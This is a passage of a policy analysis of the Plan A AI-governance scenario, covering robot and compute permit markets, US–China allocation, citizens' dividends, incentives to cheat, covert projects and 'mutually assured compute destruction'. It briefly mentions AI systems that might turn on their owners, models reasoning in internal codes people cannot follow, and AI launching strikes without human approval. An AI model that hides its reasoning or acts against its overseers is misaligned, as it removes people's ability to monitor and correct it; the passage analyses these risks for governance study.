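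Its prices were much less steady. A permit to emit a ton cost less than $200 for most of the 1990s, rose to about $1,600 in late 2005 when companies expected stricter rules, and sold for less than a dollar in 2012. By then, new state-by-state limits had made the national permits almost useless. If a robot permit could lose nearly all its value because of a court case or a new regulation, companies would struggle to plan factories around it.

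The **European Union's carbon market**, which opened in 2005, shows that prices can collapse when there are too many permits. Governments relied on companies' estimates of their own emissions, and the first year's permits exceeded actual emissions by about 4%. When the figures came out in spring 2006, the price fell from around €30 a tonne to about half that within days. It reached almost zero in 2007, partly because companies couldn't save those permits for the next period. After the 2008 financial crisis, lower industrial output led to a surplus of around 2 billion permits, and the price fell below €5. The EU began withdrawing surplus permits automatically in 2019, and the price briefly passed €100 in 2023. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the market were about half their 2005 level, though subsidies for renewable energy also contributed.

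An oversupply of 4% halved the price when the total was nearly constant. Nobody could forecast demand for robots to within 4% in an economy where their number might quadruple in a year. Under Plan A, permits would therefore probably be very expensive in some years and cost almost nothing in others, unless the Consortium adjusted the total or set a minimum auction price.

The **Montreal Protocol** is the closest match to a cap on manufacturing, since it limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce. One country can transfer part of its production right to another if their combined output stays within their combined limits. This let chemical companies close small plants and concentrate production in fewer places. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals, compared with 1990 levels. It is hard to tell how much the transfers contributed, as opposed to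 the bans and the arrival of affordable substitutes.

To meet its obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the United States capped ozone-depleting chemicals and gave producers and importers tradable permits. Congress also taxed the most common of these chemicals at $1.37 a pound in 1990, rising to $5.35 by 1995. High prices encouraged smuggling, and customs officers seized large amounts in Miami during the 1990s. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making CFC-11 again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China, but this method would not work for robots because they leave no such trace in the atmosphere.

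All three systems were designed to reduce or end something harmful that companies could replace with a cleaner fuel or another chemical. A cap on robots would limit something that nearly every company wanted more of, and the cap would have to keep rising very quickly. The three systems show that regulators can count permits and enforce a total, but they provide little evidence about how companies would respond to a cap on something in such high demand.

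### A cap-and-trade system for efficient AI

Bornstein and Bedi have published the most detailed design for an AI permit market, though they want to reward efficiency rather than limit growth. They estimate that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 H100s, costing $3.6 billion, just to answer its users' 2.5 billion daily prompts, which is far more than a university or start-up could afford. (The estimate uses the lower of the two speeds for an H100, so the true number may be much smaller.)

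Their system would apply only to running models for customers, and only at companies that use more than a set amount of compute. It would exempt training because they think a cap there would damage research. Each company would receive free permits for electrical power based on the benchmarking formula, with the number of operations it performs as the output and the power needed per operation as the benchmark. A company with efficient chips or software would have permits left over, which it could save or sell.

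They support the idea with a mathematical model. A company that performs x operations gets answers with an error of 1/x^k, where k is a positive number, and pays a cost of a for each operation. It minimises the sum of the two by choosing

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits trade at a price b per operation, the company chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is always smaller. For instance, if k is 1 and the permit costs as much as the operation itself, the company performs about 29% fewer operations. Their simulations agree, and they also find that a company with enough free permits ends up better off than it would be without the system, since it can sell the ones it doesn't use.

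This result shows only that companies use less of something when it costs more, and a tax of b would have the same effect. The model also treats each company's allowance as fixed, but in the proposal the allowance depends on how many operations the company performs. A company that expands would later receive more permits, which would offset part of the cost of expanding. If the allowance adjusted immediately, a company that exactly matched the benchmark would have no reason to cut back.

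For the same reason, the proposal doesn't cap the total amount of compute. As chips become more efficient, a company can perform more operations with the same power. This is a sensible way to reward efficiency, but it wouldn't limit an intelligence explosion. Exempting training would also leave out the activity that most worries Plan A's supporters. A safety regime could still use the market rules if it replaced the allocation formula with a fixed total and counted chips instead of watts.

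### When phones and laptops would need a cap

Plan A's limits on compute apply to specialised AI chips, but enough ordinary devices could in principle do the same work. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. But doubling the number of phones and computers would halve the share that a secret project would need to gather, from 5–10% to 2.5–5%.

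If production seemed likely to reach Plan A's trigger of about twice today's level, governments could cap the number of ordinary consumer chips and let companies trade permits for them. They could allow unlimited production of chips redesigned so that they can't train AI. Devices with ordinary chips would cost more, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to switch to the new design.

At current growth rates, production would not double until the mid-2030s. In Plan A's scenario, it could double much sooner, because an industry that grew as fast as the scenario's economy would double in one to two years. The trigger is also based on production, while the danger depends on how many devices people own and how powerful they are. Faster chips could bring the threshold closer even if production levelled off, so a cap on consumer chips would need to limit compute as well as the number of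 devices.

Redesigned chips may be hard to make secure. In 2021, Nvidia began selling graphics cards with a built-in limit meant to deter cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by the following year, miners could get around it on most of the others. A restriction on AI training would have to survive attacks by governments, which have far more resources than cryptocurrency miners.

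## Who would receive the permits and the money?

Plan A's figures imply 230 million robots worldwide in 2032. At $200,000 each, permits for that many robots would be worth $46 trillion, about one and a half times current annual US output. Governments would have to divide that value first between countries and then between the companies and citizens of each country.

### Splitting the total between countries

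Negotiators could base each country's share on the robots it already has, its population or its output. They could also give every country the same number, or bargain over the shares. The table applies each rule to 230 million robots, using figures for 2024 or 2025.

| Rule | United States | China | Which of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots already installed | 9%, or 20 million | 43%, or 100 million | China, five to one |
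| Population | 4%, or 10 million | 17%, or 39 million | China, four to one |
| Manufacturing output | 17%, or 39 million | 28%, or 64 million | China |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 26%, or 60 million | 17%, or 38 million | United States |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 15%, or 34 million | 20%, or 45 million | China |
| Equal shares for 193 countries | 0.5%, or 1.2 million | 0.5%, or 1.2 million | Neither |
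| Plan A's negotiated split | 35%, or 80 million | 20%, or 46 million | United States |

Chinese factories have around 2 million robots, about 4.5 times as many as factories in Japan, which ranks second according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). American factories have roughly 400,000. If permits were allocated by output as a compromise, each country's share would depend on how negotiators defined output. At market exchange rates, the United States would get about 50% more than China, but China would get more if output were adjusted for its lower prices or included only manufacturing.

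The reviewer who thought $200,000 too low for a permit expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious rule for the two sides to agree on. He points out that a limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to shares based on the robots each country has when it signs. The table supports him, though a limit per person would cut China's lead only from about 5:1 to 4:1.

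Negotiators might try to mix two rules:

share = w × (share of world GDP) + (1 − w) × (share of existing robots)

If w is 0.79 and GDP is measured at market exchange rates, the two countries get about 22% each. But both governments can work out what share each value of w would give them, so they would end up bargaining over w instead.

In Plan A's scenario, China's share of robots falls to less than half its current level, and the American share rises about fourfold, to more than it would be under any other rule in the table. The same split applies to compute, where the United States starts far ahead. In early 2025, American sites had roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and Chinese sites had about 15%. Each country would therefore accept a smaller share in the field where it now leads, which makes a joint deal on robots and chips easier to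 defend than a separate deal on either. But the United States would keep its lead in compute, while China would lose its lead in robots and come second in both. Some readers of Plan A doubt that China would sign a treaty that made American superiority permanent.

Neither country would have to scrap any robots. China's 46 million would be 23 times as many as its factories have today. But China would lose its relative position, which matters a great deal if robots can make weapons.

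Any split would also need revising as populations and economies changed. One of Plan A's authors, replying to criticism that the deal lacks decision procedures, wrote that the AI Futures Project team had debated how much structure to impose and chose to let countries handle matters case by case. Under that approach, every revision of the split would invite a new dispute, because moving one percentage point of the 2032 total from one country to another would transfer 2.3 million permits, worth $460 billion.

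### Countries with little industry

A split based on existing robots would be worst for countries that have hardly any. A country of 100 million people with 1,000 robots today would get about 50,000 in 2032, or one for every 2,000 people. Under Plan A, the United States would get about one for every four people. If every country's ceiling then grew at the same rate, the poorer country could not catch up while the cap lasted.

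GDP is not much better as a basis. Low-income countries have more than 600 million people but produce about 0.5% of world output, so they would share a little over 1 million robots, roughly one for every 550 people. Equal national shares would help small countries more than poor ones. A Pacific island state with 10,000 people would get about 120 robots per person, while India would get one for every 1,200 people.

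Under a split by population, the country of 100 million people would get 2.8 million permits. If it had no use for them yet, it could sell them for $560 billion, or $5,600 per person, which is more than many poor countries produce per person in a year. But the buyers would build their factories elsewhere, leaving the seller with money but no industry. It could avoid this by leasing the permits for a year at a time and taking them back once it had the power stations and engineers to use them.

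Plan A's 45% share for all countries other than the United States and China comes to about 104 million robots, or one for every 62 people, compared with one for every 31 in China. According to Astral Codex Ten, these other countries would also get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but would take part only as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would therefore have little power to stop the United States and China from cutting the 45% later.

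In the scenario, the American government also makes cash payments to about 4 billion adults abroad, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* Each adult gets an average of $1,200 a year at first, rising to $10,000 by 2035. People in China, which has its own AI boom, get nothing. The payments initially cost $4.8 trillion a year, around 20 times what all rich countries now give in aid. A future Congress could end them in a single budget. A country that owned permits would have a firmer claim, because other governments would have to break the treaty to take the permits away.

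### Auctions, free permits and equal permits

The cap makes robots scarce, so the American permits are worth $16 trillion in total, however the government issues them. The method of issuing them determines who gets that money.

If the government auctions the permits, it receives the money and can pass it on to citizens as a dividend. Buteau argues that Plan A depends partly on this dividend, because the deal would fail politically if the public bore the disruption while a few firms took the gains.

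If the government gave the permits free to existing companies, their shareholders would receive the $16 trillion. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most of the money would go to people who are already rich. Free permits would not lower prices for customers, because a company that uses a permit gives up the $200,000 it could have got by selling it, and so charges as if it had paid for it. European power companies raised electricity prices after 2005 even though they received their carbon permits free. Company taxes would recover part of the gain, but much less than an auction would raise.

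Permanent free permits would also create a lobby against any later increase in the cap, since new permits would reduce the value of old ones. New York limited its taxi licences in 1937 and let owners sell them. By 2014 a licence cost about $1 million, and owners fought ride-hailing companies whose drivers didn't need one.

The third method is to give every adult an equal number of permits. With about 270 million American adults, each would get roughly 0.3 of a robot permit, worth about $59,000, and sell it to companies through a broker. Citizens would receive as much money as if the government auctioned the permits and paid out all the proceeds. But they would own the permits, so a government would have to take away their property to stop the payments. People might sell their permits for too little. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many who needed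 cash sold them for very little, and a small number of buyers ended up with valuable businesses. Permits that last only one year would limit the damage, because someone who sold for too little would get new ones the next year.

### Could permits pay for the dividend?

Plan A's citizens' dividend of $45,000 in 2032 can be checked against the plan's own ceiling and permit price. Benzinga quotes the scenario as paying out the "majority of compute and robot permit fees" to "all American adults". There are about 270 million American adults, so paying each of them $45,000 would cost about $12.2 trillion.

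| Robots whose owners pay | Revenue | Per American | Per adult | Share of revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 million | $16 trillion | $47,000 | $59,000 | 76% |
| Only the 60 million added that year | $12 trillion | $35,000 | $44,000 | 101% |

The second row assumes that the number of robots grows from 20 million to 80 million during the year. If all 80 million need paid permits, the dividend takes 76% of the revenue, which fits the word "majority". If only the 60 million new robots need them, the revenue falls slightly short of the dividend, even if all of it goes to the dividend. The payments to adults abroad would raise the total cost to about $17 trillion, more than robot permits bring in on either assumption.

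Compute permits would have to make up the rest, and their price is unknown. The American ceiling for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, so a permit price of $1,000 per unit would raise $5 trillion, or $18,500 per adult. A price of about $200 would cover the rest if companies also paid for permits for all 80 million robots. The dividend in 2032 is therefore plausible if companies want the permits as much as the scenario assumes.

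How often owners would pay is less clear. If they paid once for each robot's lifetime, each year's revenue would depend on how many robots companies added that year, and it would drop sharply if the Consortium froze the total. Yearly fees would bring in steadier revenue. The dividend, however, would be paid every year. *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast that interviewed two of the plan's authors, describes it as $1 million a year, growing to $10 million by 2040.

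The dividend reaches $1 million by 2035 in Benzinga's account, about 22 times the 2032 payment. Astral Codex Ten gives $1.6 million for the same year and explains that the scenario ties the dividend to compute because most other goods become so cheap that ordinary prices are a poor guide. Economic growth of 80% a year would explain only part of the 22-fold rise, since it would make the economy just under six times larger after three years. But the share of work done by machines also rises from 20% to 85%, so the value of their work would grow about 25-fold, roughly in line with the dividend. The later payments are consistent with the rest of the scenario, but they depend completely on its forecasts of growth and automation.

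According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both the forecast of 50% growth in 2032 and the idea that permit revenue from data centres alone could pay for more welfare. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* attributes most of the disagreement to whether AI will become capable enough to cause explosive growth. If it doesn't, companies would not pay $200,000 for a robot permit, and the dividend would be much smaller. But far fewer people would have lost their jobs, so people would also need the dividend less.

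### Could a few companies buy most of the permits?

Buying half the American permits would cost $8 trillion, which would deter anyone from buying them just to keep robots away from competitors. Permits could still become concentrated through ordinary bidding. If one company's AI lets a robot earn $400,000 a year and its rivals' robots earn $200,000, that company can outbid them for every permit it can use. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* warns that a few large firms already dominate the industry because of advantages in compute, capital, data and distribution.

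Plan A's main protection is shared research, which would give many companies equally good systems. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that AI would by then be a commodity, with many equivalent products competing for customers. No firm could then outbid everyone by having better AI, but a firm with cheaper capital or more customers still could.

A limit on how many permits one company may hold would deal with those advantages more directly. Iceland, which gives fishing companies tradable shares of the national catch, allows no company more than 12% of the total. But the ten largest still hold more than half, and critics complain that companies with linked owners can exceed the limit together. A regulator of robot production would need to know who ultimately owned each bidder. It could also reserve some permits for small firms, or exempt those firms from needing permits, as Bornstein and Bedi would exempt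 small users of compute.

The state could end up with too much control instead. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government that considered AI companies too powerful would not take them over. American law provides ways to do this in an emergency, and the idea might be popular with voters. The state alone would then hold the permits, run the robots and pay the dividend. Auctioning the permits to many private companies would divide power more widely.

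### Governments that need the permit money

A finance ministry that relied on permit revenue would have a reason to choose the cap that raised the most money, even if that cap was unsafe. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of caps and taxes, that a robot's work is worth $300,000 when there are 80 million robots, that this value falls by a fifth each time the number of robots doubles, and that each robot costs $100,000 to buy. If every robot needs a permit, the revenue is as follows.

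| Robots allowed | Price of a permit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | $200,000 | $16 trillion |
| 320 million | $92,000 | $29 trillion |
| 730 million | $47,000 | $34 trillion |
| 1.3 billion | $23,000 | $29 trillion |
| 2.4 billion | $0 | $0 |

At 80 million robots, the ministry would want a looser cap, because allowing more robots would raise more money. Above 730 million, it would want to stop growth even if more robots were safe. If the cap rose fourfold a year, it would pass 2.4 billion robots in 2035, and robot permits would stop raising money in the year when the dividend is supposed to reach $1 million. Demand would probably grow with the economy, which would delay this, but a dividend funded by permits would still shrink as robots became plentiful.

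Citizens would in turn depend on the government. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* raises the worry that a basic income relies on the state continuing to support people whose labour has become comparatively worthless. Democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed educated workers, who lived close together in cities and could strike. One suggestion is to give citizens their own capital and switches that could turn off some of the machines, so that citizens would still have some bargaining power.

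The Next Web (2026) describes OpenAI's less drastic version, in which a public wealth fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. The article compares this fund to the one in Alaska that pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. If a government put permit revenue into such a fund, the payments could continue after permits became worthless. A government could still cut them, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 when he reduced the dividend by about half to help with a budget deficit. The state's highest court ruled that he could.

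Automatic rules might make such cuts harder. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026. According to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, payments would begin when economic measures crossed set thresholds, for example after a sustained fall in the share of people working, rather than when politicians chose. A legislature could still repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, Anthropic's economic proposals, which Windfall Trust summarises, would draw on several sources of money, including taxes on consumption, capital gains and AI use. A government with all of these sources would have less reason to adjust the robot cap for the sake of its budget. It would also help if a separate body with no responsibility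 for spending set the cap.

### Jobs against growth

The reviewer also expects the cap to divide American politics, with Democrats demanding a strict limit to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a loose one to create wealth. If control of Congress changed every few years, companies could not plan factories around the limit, and other countries could not rely on the American position.

A dividend would soften this conflict without ending it, because it would affect households very differently. Suppose each worker loses a $60,000 job and each couple receives a $90,000 dividend. A couple who both worked would be $30,000 worse off, a couple with one earner would be $30,000 better off, and a retired couple would gain the full $90,000. Cheaper goods would help all of them, but two-earner families and well-paid professionals would still have the strongest reasons to want fewer robots, while retired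 people might want whatever number produced the largest dividend.

Even a president who supported the plan could not settle this alone. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Congress controls laws and spending, courts decide property claims, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Consent requires two-thirds of the senators present, so a treaty that included the cap would normally need votes from both parties. If the treaty set limits for several years, they would be harder to change after each election, but the parties would have to agree on the numbers at the start.

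The reviewer suggests leaving the robot cap out of the main deal and adding it a year or two later. This would keep the dispute over jobs from delaying the limits on compute. But he expects a large shock to employment around 2031 and thinks Americans would demand something like a robot cap before then, while China's government would face less pressure. The United States might then limit its own robots first, which would leave it with less to offer China in return for a similar limit.

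## Would countries keep to the limits, and what if they stopped?

A government that secretly exceeded its robot limit could gain a military lead over every country that obeyed, and a government that suspected a rival of cheating might break the deal first. Plan A gives the deal only about an even chance of reaching 2040 without collapsing or seriously weakening. By then, the world would have far more robots and chips than when the deal began, so a late collapse could be more dangerous than having no deal.

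### The incentive to cheat

A country that grew faster than the others for long enough could outproduce all of them together. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this possibility in a podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* Suppose a country has a share s of world output, and its output multiplies by a each year while everyone else's multiplies by b. It equals the rest of the world combined after

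ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(a/b) years.

In Astral Codex Ten's example of an industrial race, one economy grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. If a country with 26% of world output, the American share today, grew at the faster rate and the rest of the world at the slower one, it would account for half of world output in less than five years. A country starting with China's 17% share would take about seven.

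The leader's advantage could also grow without extra effort. If a country's growth rate doubles each time its number of robots increases eightfold, a country with twice as many robots as its rival would grow about 26% faster, provided it kept its improved designs secret.

Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology. This fits past growth of 2% to 3% a year, at which an economy doubles in 23 to 35 years. But the comparison works only if the extra output comes from better technology. A country with twice as many factories of the same kind would have more drones than its rival, but not more advanced ones.

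Authoritarian states may have an advantage in an industrial race because they can hold down consumption, and Davidson and MacAskill consider whether such states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. At Binder's growth rates for factories staffed round the clock, an economy that consumed nothing would take less than three years to double in size relative to one that fed and housed its people. No government could cut consumption to zero, so the true advantage would be smaller. A cap that both sides obeyed would remove most of that advantage, which gives an authoritarian government more reason to cheat.

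Other countries can discourage cheating by making it likely to fail or very costly. Let G be what a government would gain by cheating successfully, L what it would lose if the others caught it in time, and p the chance that they do. On average, cheating pays if

p < G/(G + L).

If a country would gain nine times as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, other countries must catch at least 90% of cheats to deter it. Since the gain could be lasting military dominance, losing some permits would be far too small a penalty.

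Fear of AI might keep governments within the limits. Kokotajlo said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on their owner, whereas its AI systems might well turn on it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that governments would respond to this danger by agreeing on a lower limit, which each would then have a reason to exceed. Fear would also do less to protect a cap on robots than a cap on AI, because a government could run its extra robots on AI systems that the Consortium had already approved and gain weapons factories with little added risk of losing control.

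### How soon could a covert project catch up?

Suppose a covert project starts with a fraction f of the legal stock of robots. If its own stock multiplies by h each year and the legal stock by g, it catches up after

ln(1/f) / ln(h/g) years.

The table shows the result for a project that starts at 1% of the legal stock.

| Covert growth per year | Legal stock frozen | Legal stock doubles yearly | Legal stock quadruples yearly |
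|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.6 years | never | never |
| 4x | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | never |
| 8x | 2.2 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

A covert project that grows eightfold a year catches up with the legal stock three times as fast if that stock is frozen as it does if the stock quadruples each year. This is the main argument for letting legal industry grow quickly, and Plan A applies it to chips. According to an author's reply to a reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, better algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not, so the plan expands legal compute and holds back algorithm research. If a covert project couldn't make any new chips, its share of compute would shrink from 1% to 0.25% after one year of fourfold legal growth and to less than 0.02% after three.

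The formula exaggerates the danger in some ways. A covert project that began with 1% of the American ceiling for 2032 would have 800,000 robots and would need 80 million to catch up with a frozen legal stock. At 1.1 kilowatts each, 80 million robots would use almost a fifth as much electricity as the United States does now. The project would need 800 million robots to catch up with a legal stock that doubled every year, and 800 billion to catch up with one that quadrupled. No government could hide 800 billion robots, so the table's figure of 6.6 years for catching up in that last case is not a realistic threat.

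Eightfold growth is also twice as fast as the highest rate in Binder's model, and a covert project would have to achieve it without buying parts openly. Epoch AI finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't rise much faster until manufacturers build new factories.

In other ways, the formula makes fast legal growth look safer than it is. A covert project that used all its robots to make weapons would not need to match the whole legal stock, and reaching 10% of it would take only half as long as catching up completely. The project might also take over legal robots. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that a country could secretly build a more capable AI and put it in charge of the large existing robot economy. In that case, the more legal robots there were, the more a country could gain by cheating.

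The legal stock might also grow more slowly than the cap allows. In the Plan A scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but by 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. If legal compute grew at a rate near the middle of that later range, a covert project that started at 1% of the legal stock and grew eightfold a year would catch up in less than three years. Legal growth therefore protects much less against covert projects in the second half of the 2030s than in the first.

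### How likely are cheating and collapse?

*Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some of the chips.

They estimate a roughly 10% chance that a covert AI project would match the best human experts before 2040 without being detected. They reason that it would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The estimate depends on continued legal growth, good monitoring, and how much research leaks out. It is about AI, so it is weak evidence on whether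 a covert robot project would succeed.

The authors think the deal itself is much more likely to fail, with about a 50% chance that it dissolves or weakens significantly by 2040. If the risk were the same every year from 2029, it would be about 6% a year. At that rate, a deal that had to last twice as long would have a one-in-four chance of surviving.

The limits could weaken without any country openly breaking them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company improving its AI with a method that a lenient regulator approved and that the company never fully explained. American officials notice, but European and American companies copy the method before the officials raise the matter. No disaster has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic crisis. A robot cap could weaken similarly, through generous exemptions or official ratings that understate how powerful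 machines are. The reader expects governments to control chips and factories better than ideas, which is encouraging for a cap on production.

Another reader points out that countries usually cheat in small, deniable ways. The threat of massive retaliation does little to prevent this, because no government would destroy a rival's industry over a few thousand robots that are unaccounted for.

### The "dry tinder" objection

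The legal growth that keeps the Consortium ahead of covert projects would make a collapse more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study it. If the fire got in, it would spread much faster than it would have before.

He calculates that in the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor C, the explosion is therefore

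5^(log₁₀ C)

times as fast. This is 25 times in 2033 and about 600 times in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Companies would also have a growing collection of published techniques that the Consortium had banned, and a country that left the deal could start using them at once. Many more companies and countries would have enough compute to try. Davidson worries that each would be tempted to start racing for fear that another would do so first.

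The figure of 600 is probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that some steps take a fixed amount of time, such as waiting a week for an experiment to finish. If 1% of a year's work could not go faster, the whole year's work would take more than three and a half days however much compute was available. If 5% could not, it would take almost three weeks, which would still leave governments very little time to respond.

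The reviewer who suggested delaying the robot cap doubts that speed is the main danger. He expects the outcome to depend more on how well researchers understand AI when the race resumes, and they would have learned a lot during the deal. Davidson agrees that the strength of the objection depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Speeding up an intelligence explosion adds little risk if it was already 99% likely to cause extinction, but Plan A could make things much worse if the risk was 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual.

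Robots add to the problem because they can build chip plants and weapons. American factories have about 400,000 robots today. If the deal collapsed when the country had 80 million, its industry would start the race more than seven doublings ahead of where it is today. A slower cap would reduce this head start but make it easier for a covert project to catch up. The paper's estimates suggest that collapse is the bigger worry, though the chance of a successful covert project might rise well above 10% if legal growth were slower.

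Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. The drawbacks are that better algorithms are more likely to leak, and that more efficient models might reason in internal codes that people can't follow, while large models can reason in readable text. He favours this approach mainly because governments could easily allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that people already relied on. The same applies to robots, so a government unsure of the right limit has a reason to start low.

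### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses the dry tinder problem by making sure that much of the new hardware would not survive if the deal collapsed. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction. In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its new ones in Canada. The host countries receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal breaks down, each side can move to seize the other's data centres, and the owner is expected to destroy its chips rather than let a rival have them. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running.

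Davidson explains that the plan also puts robots and chip plants in zones that the rival could easily destroy, because any that survived could soon replace the lost data centres. Robots might carry a mechanism that disables them if the deal ends. But a robot that had left its zone to work on a farm or in a hospital would be much harder to find and destroy, and its owner would have a strong reason to remove the mechanism.

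Building everything within a rival's reach would itself be difficult. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, citing a chatbot, put Mongolia's power capacity at about 2 gigawatts. An author replied that new power stations would be built alongside the data centres. Even if chips became ten times as efficient as an H100, the American ceiling of 5 billion H100-equivalents would need about 350 gigawatts, roughly 175 times Mongolia's estimated capacity.

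Davidson doubts that countries would respond quickly enough to a broken deal, or that they would all be willing to respond. If an intelligence explosion takes only days, the other side must notice and respond within days. By then, the country that broke the deal might have copied its AI models elsewhere, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or sent troops to guard its data centres. A deal among more countries would be harder to enforce. For example, if only China could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

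Davidson is most worried that a government would choose not to act when another country broke the deal. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would deter countries from punishing the violator. If the United States started racing, China could destroy American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. Destroying the zones as well would wipe out most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

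A collapse of the deal would also affect the United States and China unequally. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. In the scenario, the United States has 1.75 times as much compute as China in 2040 but ten times as much in storage, so China would fall much further behind if both sides put their stored chips to use. The United States might even gain from a collapse, at least in compute, which could make its promises less believable to China.

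Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch the strikes without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's industry. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year would add up to nearly 10% over a decade, about the same as the authors' estimate of the chance that a covert project succeeds. A system that could shut down one zone at a time would be easier to use against small violations, though it would do less to stop a full race.

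### Battleships and oil quotas

Countries have tried before to cap something they each wanted more of. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan was allowed 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and accepted 60%. Plan A's split would give China 57% as many robots as the United States.

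The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race in battleships for more than a decade, and the largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. But it limited only the size of cruisers, to 10,000 tons each, and not their number, so navies competed by building large cruisers instead. A 1930 treaty capped cruiser fleets too. There was some cheating, and Italy built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit.

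The naval limits ended because Japan withdrew openly, not because of cheating. Japan demanded equal limits in 1934, and when Britain and the United States refused, it gave the required two years' notice. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The following year, Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, well over the old maximum of 35,000. China might likewise accept a smaller share of robots while it feared American AI and reject it later. Rivals would also have much less time to respond, because robots that quadrupled every year would increase 256-fold in the four years it took to build the Yamato.

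The oil exporters' organisation OPEC, by contrast, has survived constant cheating. It has set production quotas since 1982, and the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that its members as a group exceeded them 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, by about 10% on average. Saudi Arabia at first made up for this by cutting its own output, from about 10 million barrels a day in the early 1980s to less than 4 million in 1985. It then gave up and increased production, and the oil price fell by more than half within months.

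Cheating on that scale would matter less if the cap rose quickly. If the cap quadruples every year, a country that exceeds it by 10% is only 25 days ahead of schedule, whereas under a frozen cap it would keep its extra robots for good. But cheating could also bring a lasting military advantage, while OPEC members who cheat gain only money. Such an advantage would give other countries a stronger reason to abandon the deal, and Saudi Arabia's experience suggests that even a patient member eventually stops complying when others cheat.

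### Prospects for a deal in late 2026

By early October 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI but had announced no joint limit on it. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. Regular talks could help officials build the contacts needed for a deal, but Trump's other statements suggest that he doesn't favor limits. Days after the announcement, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

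Kokotajlo hopes for closer cooperation than ordinary arms control involves. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox's podcast, he compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other still coordinated constantly. But that alliance depended on a common enemy and broke down soon after Germany's defeat. A deal on AI would also depend on both governments continuing to see AI as a shared threat.

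He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese AI progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This would not work for robots, because China makes its own, and a cap adopted only by the United States would increase China's lead.

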